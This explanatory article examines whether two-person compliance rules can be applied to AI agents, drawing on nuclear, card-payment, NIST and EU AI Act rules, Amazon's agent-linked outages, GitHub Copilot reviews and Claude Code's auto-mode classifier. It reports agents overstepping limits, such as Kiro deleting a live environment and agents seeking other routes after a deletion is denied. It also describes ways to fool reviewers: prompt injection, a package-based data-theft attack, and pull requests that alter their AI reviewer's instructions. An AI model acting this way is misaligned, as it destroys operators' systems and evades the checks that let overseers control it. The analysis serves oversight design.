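# Per-action human approval of AI agents under two-person compliance rules

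## What two-person rules require and why AI agents strain them

A two-person rule, or dual control, prevents anyone from completing a certain act without a second authorised person. Banks apply such rules to large payments, card processors to encryption keys, hospitals to some drug doses and armed forces to nuclear weapons. The rules developed around work done by people at human speed. An AI agent can take thousands of steps in a day, and whether a two-person rule remains workable at that pace depends on what the second person must do and how many of the steps the rule covers.

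### Agents, actions and approvals

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions. A chatbot can explain how to pay a supplier, but an agent with access to the company's accounts can open the invoice, look up the supplier, fill in the payment and send it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference from earlier generative models. Its companion report on managing agents lists human oversight as one of ten principles.

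An action is one step in which an agent reads or changes something outside itself, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a payment. Most of what an agent does in a working day is look things up, so counting reads as actions affects the arithmetic below.

Per-action approval requires a person to agree to each of an AI agent's actions before it runs. The agent stops, shows the command it proposes and waits for a yes. The attraction is that nothing happens without a human's agreement. Per-action approval covers far more steps than the compliance rules described below, but it usually requires only one person.

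### Four rules and what they cover

The strictest of the four governs American nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014, last amended in 2021), nobody may work on a nuclear weapon, or on certain components that each military department designates, unless a second authorised person is present. Both people "must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed" and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised step on a weapon. The instruction requires team members to be certified under a personnel reliability programme, to complete surety training (nuclear safety, security and control) and to be able to spot a wrong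 act promptly. Units also mark out "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone.

Even here, the requirement has exceptions. A specific safety rule can permit one person to work alone, and an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon suspends the requirement (a war plan exercise does not count as one). Under the manual, units must also keep the number of people at an operation to the minimum the work needs, so its drafters evidently did not think that having more people watching is always better.

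The next rule comes from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which binds organisations that handle card data. Its requirement 3.7.6 concerns the keys that encrypt the data. WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* reproduces the wording from version 4.0.1. Where staff carry out manual operations on cleartext (unencrypted) keys, the organisation must have procedures that include "managing these operations using split knowledge and dual control". The objective is that nobody may know a cleartext secret or private key, and no single person may carry out an operation that involves one.

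The PCI Security Standards Council, the industry body behind the standard, defines split knowledge as a method by which two or more parties hold key components that "individually convey no knowledge of the resultant cryptographic key". Cutting a key in two does not qualify. If two custodians each hold 64 bits of a 128-bit key, each has only 2^64 possibilities left to try instead of 2^128. A sound method is to pick a random 128-bit string A, compute B = K ⊕ A (where K is the key and ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ), and give A to one custodian and B to the other. Either string alone is consistent with every possible key, but the custodians can recover K together by computing A ⊕ B.

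Requirement 3.7.6 applies only to manual operations, so it does not apply if a hardware device generates and stores the key and no employee ever sees it in cleartext. An organisation can therefore meet the objective by removing people from the operation. This is some precedent for automation, but a poor one for an agent that can read a whole cleartext key.

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, from which organisations choose the ones they need. Its entry on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), calls for this control on "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions". Two authorised people must approve a command before it can execute, which is meant to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider the risk of delay where public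 or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that different individuals should hold, and to set access rights to match. It does not require two people to look at the same command. NIST gives the example of keeping the staff who administer access controls from also administering audit functions, so that nobody can both grant themselves access and alter the log afterwards.

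The fourth rule is the only one written for AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and its fifth paragraph adds a duty for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act or decide based on an identification unless at least two natural persons have each checked and confirmed it separately. Both must be competent, trained and authorised to do so. A natural person in law is a human being, so an AI model cannot be one of the two.

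The two-person requirement covers a narrow class of systems. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Unlocking a phone with a face falls outside this class. The European Commission's examples also exclude a camera at a stadium entrance that people must step in front of to get in. Even within the class, the requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are therefore exempt only where a law makes that judgement, but the exemption applies in settings where a wrong match could deprive someone of their liberty.

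The duty also does not bind anyone yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Under the amended *Article 113*, the sections containing Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Article 6(2). These are the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date for them.

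None of these rules covers every step of the work it governs. The card standard covers manual work on cleartext keys but not the millions of encryptions later done with those keys. An organisation that adopts AC-3(2) chooses which commands it applies to. A related NIST control, reproduced on Tenable's *Dual Authorization* page, is narrower still and requires two people only when someone moves or deletes audit information that the organisation has specified. Under Article 14(5), a system may compare a hundred thousand faces with no human involved, and the duty begins when somebody wants to act on a match. The nuclear rule comes closest to covering everything because it applies to "any operation", but operations with nuclear weapons are rare, slow and scripted.

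### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Two-person" is a loose label in practice, and an auditor who asks for one arrangement may be looking at another.

Dual control is symmetrical in that both people take part in the same act, which cannot happen unless both do. Version 1.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary* describes two or more separate entities, "usually persons", acting together, with both equally responsible. The word "usually" could allow a machine to be one of the entities, while the EU's term "natural persons" rules that out.

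Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can start, approve and record the same transaction. It governs who holds which role over time, so one clerk may approve every payment alone if a second person creates the payments and a third reconciles the accounts. Small offices struggle with this, and public bodies make allowances. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff?* lets a department without enough staff rely on a second reviewer if it keeps evidence of the review. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* standard calls for compensating controls when agencies cannot split the roles. These are safeguards used in place of the prescribed one, such as closer auditing and tighter personnel security.

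Bank payments usually use a maker-checker arrangement. The maker prepares the act, and a different party, the checker, must confirm it before it takes effect. As in dual control, the act needs both parties, but their roles are unequal and come in sequence. The checker sees a finished item, often only as a few fields on a screen, and did not watch the maker prepare it.

In per-action approval, the agent proposes an action and usually one person approves it. On a process chart this looks like maker and checker, with software as the maker. Whether that satisfies a two-person rule depends on the rule's wording. "Two authorized individuals" and "two natural persons" rule it out unless a second human joins, while a bank's internal policy that only requires a different party to confirm may allow it. Some organisations count the employee who launched the agent as the other person, which raises the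 question of whether that employee reviewed anything.

### What the second person is for

Two-person rules are meant to stop dishonest insiders, catch mistakes and establish who is responsible. A second person who serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

Protection against a dishonest insider depends on the two people being independent. Suppose one employee in a hundred would steal if they could do it alone. If pairs are assigned at random, both members are willing in one pair out of 10,000. The Missouri Office of Administration bases its standard on the same idea, that malicious collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. The real risk is higher than one in 10,000, because a thief can choose a partner or spend months persuading one, which is why NIST suggests rotation. The second person need not always be skilled. A custodian of one key component,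 for example, only has to guard it and never share it, which requires no judgment. But the person must be hard to corrupt, and the act must be technically impossible without them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) even excludes some people who may know the weapon better than anyone. It bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections, from two-person teams that could give access to a weapon.

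Catching mistakes needs nearly the opposite qualities. The second person has to know the task, see the evidence and have the time and attention to look. Call the share of faulty items that a reviewer stops the catch rate, and the remainder the miss rate. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults, and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. Now suppose that the second reviewer tends to trust the first, and so overlooks nine out of ten of the faults that the first let through. The pair then misses 9%, and the second salary has bought one percentage point. In general the pair's miss rate is

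m₁ × m₂|₁

where m₁ is the first reviewer's miss rate and m₂|₁ is the second reviewer's miss rate on the items that the first has already missed. Everything turns on that conditional term. The nuclear rule tries to keep it low by demanding that each person can detect a wrong procedure, and Article 14(5) by demanding separate verification. The same article, in its fourth paragraph, also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. With an agent as maker, automation bias can push up the miss rates of both reviewers at once.

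A two-person rule meant to fix responsibility depends least on the second person's scrutiny and most on documentation. The organisation needs a named human with the authority to decide, and a lasting record. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller warns departments that auditors will look at how they document the separation of duties. In *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, EU lawmakers explain the biometric rule: two people should confirm a match because a wrong one has significant consequences for the person concerned. To avoid needless burden or delay, they allow that the two may come from the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that automatic log entries could be enough to record the separate checks.

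That concession is sensible, but it also shows that a control can fully serve the purpose of assigning responsibility while catching no faults. A log entry proves that two accounts confirmed a match at certain times. It doesn't show whether a reviewer compared the two faces or was rubber-stamping, which means approving without the examination needed to notice a fault. An auditor who reads only the log will pass the control in either case.

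Mistakes and malice are harder to tell apart when the actor is an AI agent. An agent has no financial motive or grudge, but an outsider can plant hidden instructions in a document that it reads. Bengio and colleagues list this technique, called prompt injection, among the things that agents need defences against. The agent then behaves like a corrupt insider, and the description it shows to the approver may be part of the deception. To catch this, a reviewer needs both the skills for catching mistakes and a source of information that the agent did not write.

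### A payments agent with 4,000 actions a day

Suppose that a company runs an agent in its accounts department. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders, looks up suppliers, drafts payments, answers queries and updates the ledger, and all this comes to 4,000 actions a day. Suppose also that a person needs 45 seconds to check one action properly. The daily workload in hours is

actions × checkers × seconds per check ÷ 3,600.

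If an agent takes 4,000 actions a day and each check takes 45 seconds, having one person check every action takes 50 hours a day. Two-person approval takes 100 hours, so supervising one agent would require twelve and a half people, each working eight hours a day without a pause.

No company will hire the reviewers this would require. More likely, one or two employees will review actions on top of their existing jobs. If a single pair had to clear all 4,000 actions in an eight-hour day, each person would have 7.2 seconds per action, which is enough time to click but not to open an invoice and compare an account number. Even this assumes that their attention holds steady all day, but reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. Permission prompts in the coding agent Claude Code offer a direct measurement of it.

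But a two-person rule on payments would not normally require any of this. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 actions release money or change a supplier's bank details, and the rule covers only those.

| Actions that need approval | Number a day | One checker | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 4,000 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| One in ten | 400 | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Payments and changes of bank details | 80 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

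The two checkers now need a total of two hours a day. They could also spend five minutes on each check, enough to open the original invoice and perhaps ring the supplier about a new account number. That would take the pair 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, less than a seventh of the time needed to check everything at 45 seconds each. Checking time also stops growing with the agent's preparatory work. If a new version reads twice as many documents to prepare the same 80 acts, checking time doubles under per-action approval but stays the same under the narrower rule.

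Much of the apparent clash between two-person rules and agents comes from reading "two people must approve payments" as "people must approve everything the payments agent does". But the narrower reading requires someone to specify in advance which actions count as payments. That is easy when the agent has a separate "release payment" tool, and much harder when it has a general command line, where the same kind of action can list a folder or empty an account. The company has to build the boundary into the agent's access rights, because a written list will not stop a command that nobody thought to include.

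The 3,920 actions outside the class are a further weakness. If the agent copies a wrong account number from a forged invoice, the error later reaches the two approvers in a neat payment summary, and both may confirm it. They catch it only if they check the invoice or a supplier record that the agent cannot edit. The unchecked actions therefore still need some safeguard, which is the reason to sort them into risk tiers, groups of actions that get the same level of checking because their possible harm is similar.

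The saving also lasts only while the acts covered by the rule stay rare. If an agent released 800 payments a day, having two people check each one would take 20 person-hours a day at 45 seconds per check, and more than 130 at five minutes.

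## Code changes by AI agents at Amazon: who counts as the second person

Software teams already apply a two-person rule to code changes, which they make many times a day. An engineer submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues can read and discuss, and another engineer approves it before it joins the main code. The practice assumes that whoever submits the edits also wrote them. When an agent writes them, the engineer who instructed it could count as either the author or the reviewer, and a company that doesn't decide which may find that no one else reviewed the edits. Amazon's outages between December 2025 and March 2026 brought this problem to public attention, although Amazon disputes much of what the press reported.

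### The outages and the reported sign-off rule

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let an in-house coding agent called Kiro change a live system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. Landymore relays the newspaper's account in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages in recent months, both small but "entirely foreseeable".

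Amazon responded on 20 February 2026, in the first of two public rebuttals that Quinn (2026) discusses in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". But its earlier statement to the Financial Times, which Landymore quotes, attributed "both instances" to user error. The two statements are consistent only if the other incident happened but did not affect AWS.

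On 2 March, customers on Amazon's shopping site saw wrong delivery times at checkout, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, had helped trigger the incident, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A much larger outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. It lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The internal documents reportedly traced this outage to a change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process, and NDTV does not link it to an AI tool.

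The retail technology teams discussed the failures at their weekly meeting on 10 March. Futurism reports that the contributing factors listed in a briefing note included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and only the earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor.

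The same newspaper reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, but an approval reserved for AI output was new. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers need no such sign-off, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Proceed with caution*. In its second rebuttal, on 11 March, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

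NDTV describes a separate measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers must have two people review their work before changing these systems' code. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called the measure "controlled friction". Amazon's denial does not clearly cover this measure, because the review rule applies to every code change on those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

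If both reports are accurate, the reset is the better-designed rule. A sign-off on AI-assisted changes works only if engineers declare that they used AI. In the one AI-related incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed a tool's advice, and a reviewer of the resulting change might have seen no sign of AI in it. The reset doesn't depend on a declaration, because Amazon can enforce it on any change to the listed systems.

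### An agent with its operator's permissions

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. In both outages they described, the engineers had not required a second person's approval, contrary to normal practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, the lack of a second approval let the agents make the changes that broke the systems.

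This can happen even when the agent follows its instructions. An access system checks whether the account behind a command has permission to run it. If an engineer's role allows deletion, the system runs a deletion command from that engineer's account and cannot tell whether the engineer or the agent wrote it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer in the December case had wider permissions than usual. Even when the authorisation prompt appears, it goes to the person who launched the agent, so approval does not involve a second person. An agent and an operator who share credentials therefore count as one party under a two-person rule.

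Amazon and its employees publicly disagree about whether the AI or the user was at fault, but both describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon's remedies after December included mandatory peer review for access to production, meaning the live systems, and the reviewer counts as a second person.

Giving the agent its own account corrects the record of who did what. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, described Amazon's version to The Register in June 2026. According to a report on the interview by The Next Web, a technology news site, every agent has an independent identity, and the logs show that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, not that Eric did it. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, made a similar change to how it credits work. According to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), the notes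 that accompany a new software version now name the developer who requested a change alongside Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Previously, they named only Copilot.

But separate accounts also create a loophole. If a system checks only that the approving account differs from the one that wrote the change, an engineer could ask an agent for a change, then approve it and merge it (add it to the main code) alone. The log would show two accounts, though only one person took part. Separate accounts also don't help if a reviewer lets an agent use the reviewer's own login, because the log will then record the agent's approval as the reviewer's.

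### A human other than the operator

GitHub closes the first loophole for its own coding agent. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who has Copilot write a pull request can't supply the required approval, so another reviewer must approve it before it can merge. In an older version of its guidance, GitHub stated more explicitly that the developer who asked for the pull request could approve it, but that this approval would not count toward the required number.

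Two-person rules are meant to stop dishonest insiders, catch mistakes and establish who is responsible. This arrangement serves the first and third purposes about as well as ordinary code review does. A dishonest engineer cannot use the agent to get a change past the rule, and the record can name both the person who requested the change and the person who approved it.

It does less to prevent mistakes. An engineer who writes code by hand has to think about each line, so by the time a colleague approves it, two people have worked through the change. An operator may only skim what the agent produced, which makes the reviewer the first person to read it closely. If each person misses 10% of faults, as assumed earlier, a careful author and a reviewer together let 1% through. If the operator reads nothing, 10% get through, and the log is the same in both cases.

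The sign-off rule reported at Amazon has this structure, but also requires the second person to be a senior engineer. That should help catch mistakes, since a senior engineer is more likely to know which change will bring down a checkout page, but it also concentrates the work on a few people. Suppose that a senior engineer has six junior colleagues, each of whom submits five AI-assisted changes a day, and that reading each change properly takes 15 minutes. The reading alone would take seven and a half hours a day. Amazon was adding to that load. Employees told the Financial Times that the company wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, while, as Roytburg recounts, it cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January.

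### Two humans besides the agent

A stricter approach does not count the agent as one of the two people. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation for protecting software from tampering, takes this approach by defining a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. At Level 4 of the source track in version 1.2, at least two trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch, a line of code that the organisation guards, such as the one it releases from. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers of someone else's upload. They must agree to the final version, so an edit made after approval needs another review. This matters more with agents, because they can push new edits minutes after a reviewer has finished.

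When an agent uploads code under its own account, two humans must review it, because the agent is not a trusted person. The operator can apparently be one of them, since the requirement does not exclude the person who asked for the change. But the operator has to read the finished code, because asking for a change is not the same as agreeing to the result.

GitHub's rule does not guarantee that two people have reviewed an agent's change. If a repository (a project's store of code) requires one approval, the change can merge once someone other than the operator has approved it, even if the operator never opened it. A team aiming for SLSA's top level could require two approvals from people other than the operator. It could also require the operator to record an approval, which GitHub permits but does not count.

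Amazon's reset goes further than SLSA, since it reportedly requires two reviewers in addition to the engineer making the change. Three people would have to collude to get malicious code in. The second reviewer may not catch more mistakes, since that depends on whether they read the code or trust the first reviewer. Responsibility may also become less clear, because each of the three named people can assume that another one read the code closely. In the example of six junior engineers, reviewing now takes 15 hours a day. That is bearable for 335 critical systems over 90 days, but probably not for a whole company indefinitely.

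### A second AI model as the reviewer

GitHub has meanwhile introduced a way to meet approval requirements without a second human. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, administrators can let Copilot's AI reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number. GitHub says these approvals satisfy the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would". The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new edits cancel the approval.

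A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's guide to code review does not specify whether Copilot may also approve that agent's work. If it may, a change could meet a one-approval requirement without any human having read it. Oddly, the model's approval would then count toward the requirement, but a review by the agent's operator would not, even if the operator had studied the code for an hour.

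A dishonest insider cannot bribe an AI reviewer but can try to mislead it, and GitHub's design leaves room for that. Copilot reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, not the branch they will join, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. A pull request can therefore carry altered instructions for its own reviewer. An administrator could reduce the risk by barring Copilot from approving changes to the files that hold the instructions. Copilot also skips certain files, including dependency files such as package.json. These list the outside software that a program loads, which gives an insider good reason to try adding malicious code through them first.

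The case for using models as reviewers is stronger when the goal is to catch mistakes. They don't get bored, and they are cheap. GitHub estimates that one review uses $0.05 to $5 of credits, depending on the effort setting. However, a reviewer from the same model family as the code's author could miss many of the faults that the author missed.

There is little evidence on how well AI reviewers check code from their own product's agent. Vaughan (2026) discusses a study of 248,641 GitHub pull requests, in which AI reviewers commented more on such code than on code from others. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on code from its own agent and 1.49 on code from others, a 58% increase. The increases for Devin and Amazon Q were 65% and 64%. But more comments don't necessarily mean that more faults are caught, and Vaughan warns that a same-product reviewer may reproduce the characteristic errors of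 the agent that wrote the code. The differences are also modest. Cliff's delta, which measures how consistently the values in one group exceed those in another on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.14 to 0.27. A seeded test, which plants known faults in a queue and counts how many the reviewer stops, would be more informative. Teams could run it with reviewers from the same developer and from a different one.

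This option is weakest on responsibility. Regulators in other fields accept a machine as the checker for some acts, but a model cannot be held responsible for a bad approval, and someone has to be responsible for having switched it on. GitHub itself tells users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

### How people review code that an agent wrote

Every arrangement with a human reviewer relies on that person examining the code. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its site now involve an agent, and it cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*. The study found that agent-written changes contained more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than human-written ones, yet reviewers felt better about approving them.

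That combination is worrying for a two-person rule because reviewers judge code partly by how it looks. They check more closely when a tired colleague submits untidy code. Agents write tidy code whether or not it is right, so appearance may no longer help reviewers decide what to check.

Interviews by GitHub's code review team suggest the opposite. Developers said they scrutinised AI-generated changes as hard as those from colleagues, and that running an AI review on their own work before handing it over improved it. But people often misjudge how careful they are, and GitHub sells the product under discussion. Both findings can also be true, since a reviewer may put in the same effort and still end up more confident in the code than they should be. Neither finding shows how many faults in agent-written code a second human catches.

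Reviewers' working conditions probably matter as well. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that monitors workplace activity, which found that focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. The analysis was not specific to code review, but review requires close reading, which suffers when people have less uninterrupted time.

### Brandwine's objection to human approval

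Brandwine doubts that having a human in the loop is the gold standard companies think it is. He says people asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web links this to normalisation of deviance, where people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. This has been a theme of Brandwine's since at least 2017.

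GitHub shows how such pressure builds. By default, a human must click a button before automated workflows, such as tests, run on Copilot's changes, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. The wait slows developers down. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets teams skip this approval if they want to move faster "despite the risks" (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

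Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even without having approved each step. Amazon adds fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Brandwine concedes that agents can get around a refusal. An agent that is supposed to upgrade a database may keep trying to delete and recreate it, and if it is denied permission to delete, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Explaining to the agent that the deletion would disrupt live systems works much better, he says. The December incident, in which an environment was deleted, looks like the same pattern.

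He is persuasive about per-action approval, although he gives no figures for how fast reviewers' performance declines. His argument applies less easily to a second sign-off on a few consequential changes, each of which deserves attention. Amazon's conduct fits that distinction. After December it made peer review mandatory for production access, and in March it reportedly required two reviewers for its most critical retail systems but not for the others.

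Accountability after the fact also cannot replace the other two purposes of a second person. It establishes who must explain an outage and may make engineers more careful about what they let an agent do, but it does not recover the 6.3 million lost orders. Fixed bans prevent harm, and they are better than any reviewer for actions that nobody should ever take. But engineers sometimes need to delete a live environment, so a company cannot simply forbid it, and the person who wants the deletion is the wrong one to confirm that it is safe.

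## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approval of every action, measured

Anthropic has published figures on the decline that Brandwine describes. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for per-action approval by default until August 2026. Before switching most approvals to software, the company measured how well people handled them.

### How the prompts worked

Claude Code's old default, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, asks for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or reach the network. Reading and searching files need no approval. Anthropic introduced an alternative in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, where it called the old default safe but conceded that nobody could start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept asking for approval.

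Users who tired of the permission prompts could click "don't ask again" or write an allow-rule that approves a type of command in advance. They could also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, which is safe but takes work to maintain and stops being isolated once the agent needs the network. Or they could turn the prompts off with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who kept the prompts accepted 93% of them, and that approving so many led to approval fatigue.

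### The classifier that took over

In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Rules written by the user or an administrator apply first. Most read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder then go ahead without review, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Anthropic said in the spring that the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, first answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the action again and reasons in writing before it decides.

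The second stage makes the system more convenient but less safe. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent taking 4,000 harmless actions a day would be wrongly blocked about 16 times. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

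The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds the contents of files and web pages so that instructions hidden there cannot reach the classifier directly. This partly solves the problem of an approver relying on the agent's own description, but the classifier often cannot tell what a command will affect. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot check whose job it is.

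Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists the actions the classifier blocks by default, including deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage, granting access rights, and merging a pull request that no human has approved. A user can lift some of these blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. Each permission normally covers one action.

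When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Neither mode satisfies a two-person rule, because manual mode involves one person and auto mode involves none until it reaches one of those limits.

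Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 28 September, Anthropic extended the default to every plan and provider, according to its changelog (2026). An enterprise developer who opens Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor now starts in auto mode unless a setting overrides it. Administrators can choose a different starting mode or turn auto mode off.

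In organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, sessions instead start in Manual mode, although developers may switch. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode in recent versions. With nobody there to approve actions, Claude Code refuses any that need approval unless a rule or program grants it. The separate Claude apps have their own timetable, and Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before it changes the default there.

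### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic ran a seeded test of per-action approval with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

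The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
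| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a human catch 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier catches alone and 76 points more than a human catches alone.

The human contributes even less than the 13.6% suggests. If people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 16. They stopped six, or 5%. In the formula for pairs of reviewers, the classifier misses 11.0%, people miss 94.8% of those, and the pair misses 10.4%. Perhaps the commands that fooled the classifier also looked harmless to people. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six catches, but there is no sign that people spot a different kind of danger than the classifier does.

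Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the approval fatigue Brandwine described, but in his account people start out doing a good job. These testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

How far this carries over to ordinary work is uncertain. The code was not the testers' own, so the command could not damage anything they cared about, and paid participants have reason to keep a session moving. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care. Anthropic does not report how many testers had seen 50 prompts before the swap, or whether its timing was random. If it wasn't, the late group may have contained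 more people who click quickly.

Anthropic also sells the replacement classifier and benefits when customers let Claude Code run for longer. It commissioned the test and reported the results itself, and its article does not list the commands used. If most of them were dangers that Anthropic had designed the classifier to block, the results would overstate how well it works. Still, developers protecting their own work would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

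The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. His larger worry is prompt injection. Anthropic's evidence on this comes from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack he thinks might succeed, in which a malicious software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before it runs the tests, and the fetching tool then steals the data.

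For two-person rules, the most important limit of Anthropic's August experiment is that it compares auto mode with people who click through a stream of prompts. Even two of them working independently would stop only about a quarter of the dangerous commands. In the spring, Anthropic had written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A trained checker who confirms a few payments a day is doing a different job from the people in the experiment, so the 13.6% figure doesn't estimate how well that person does it.

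### What users do with the prompts

In Anthropic's usage data from real work, users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Anthropic thinks the contrast suggests that many people approve single commands by reflex.

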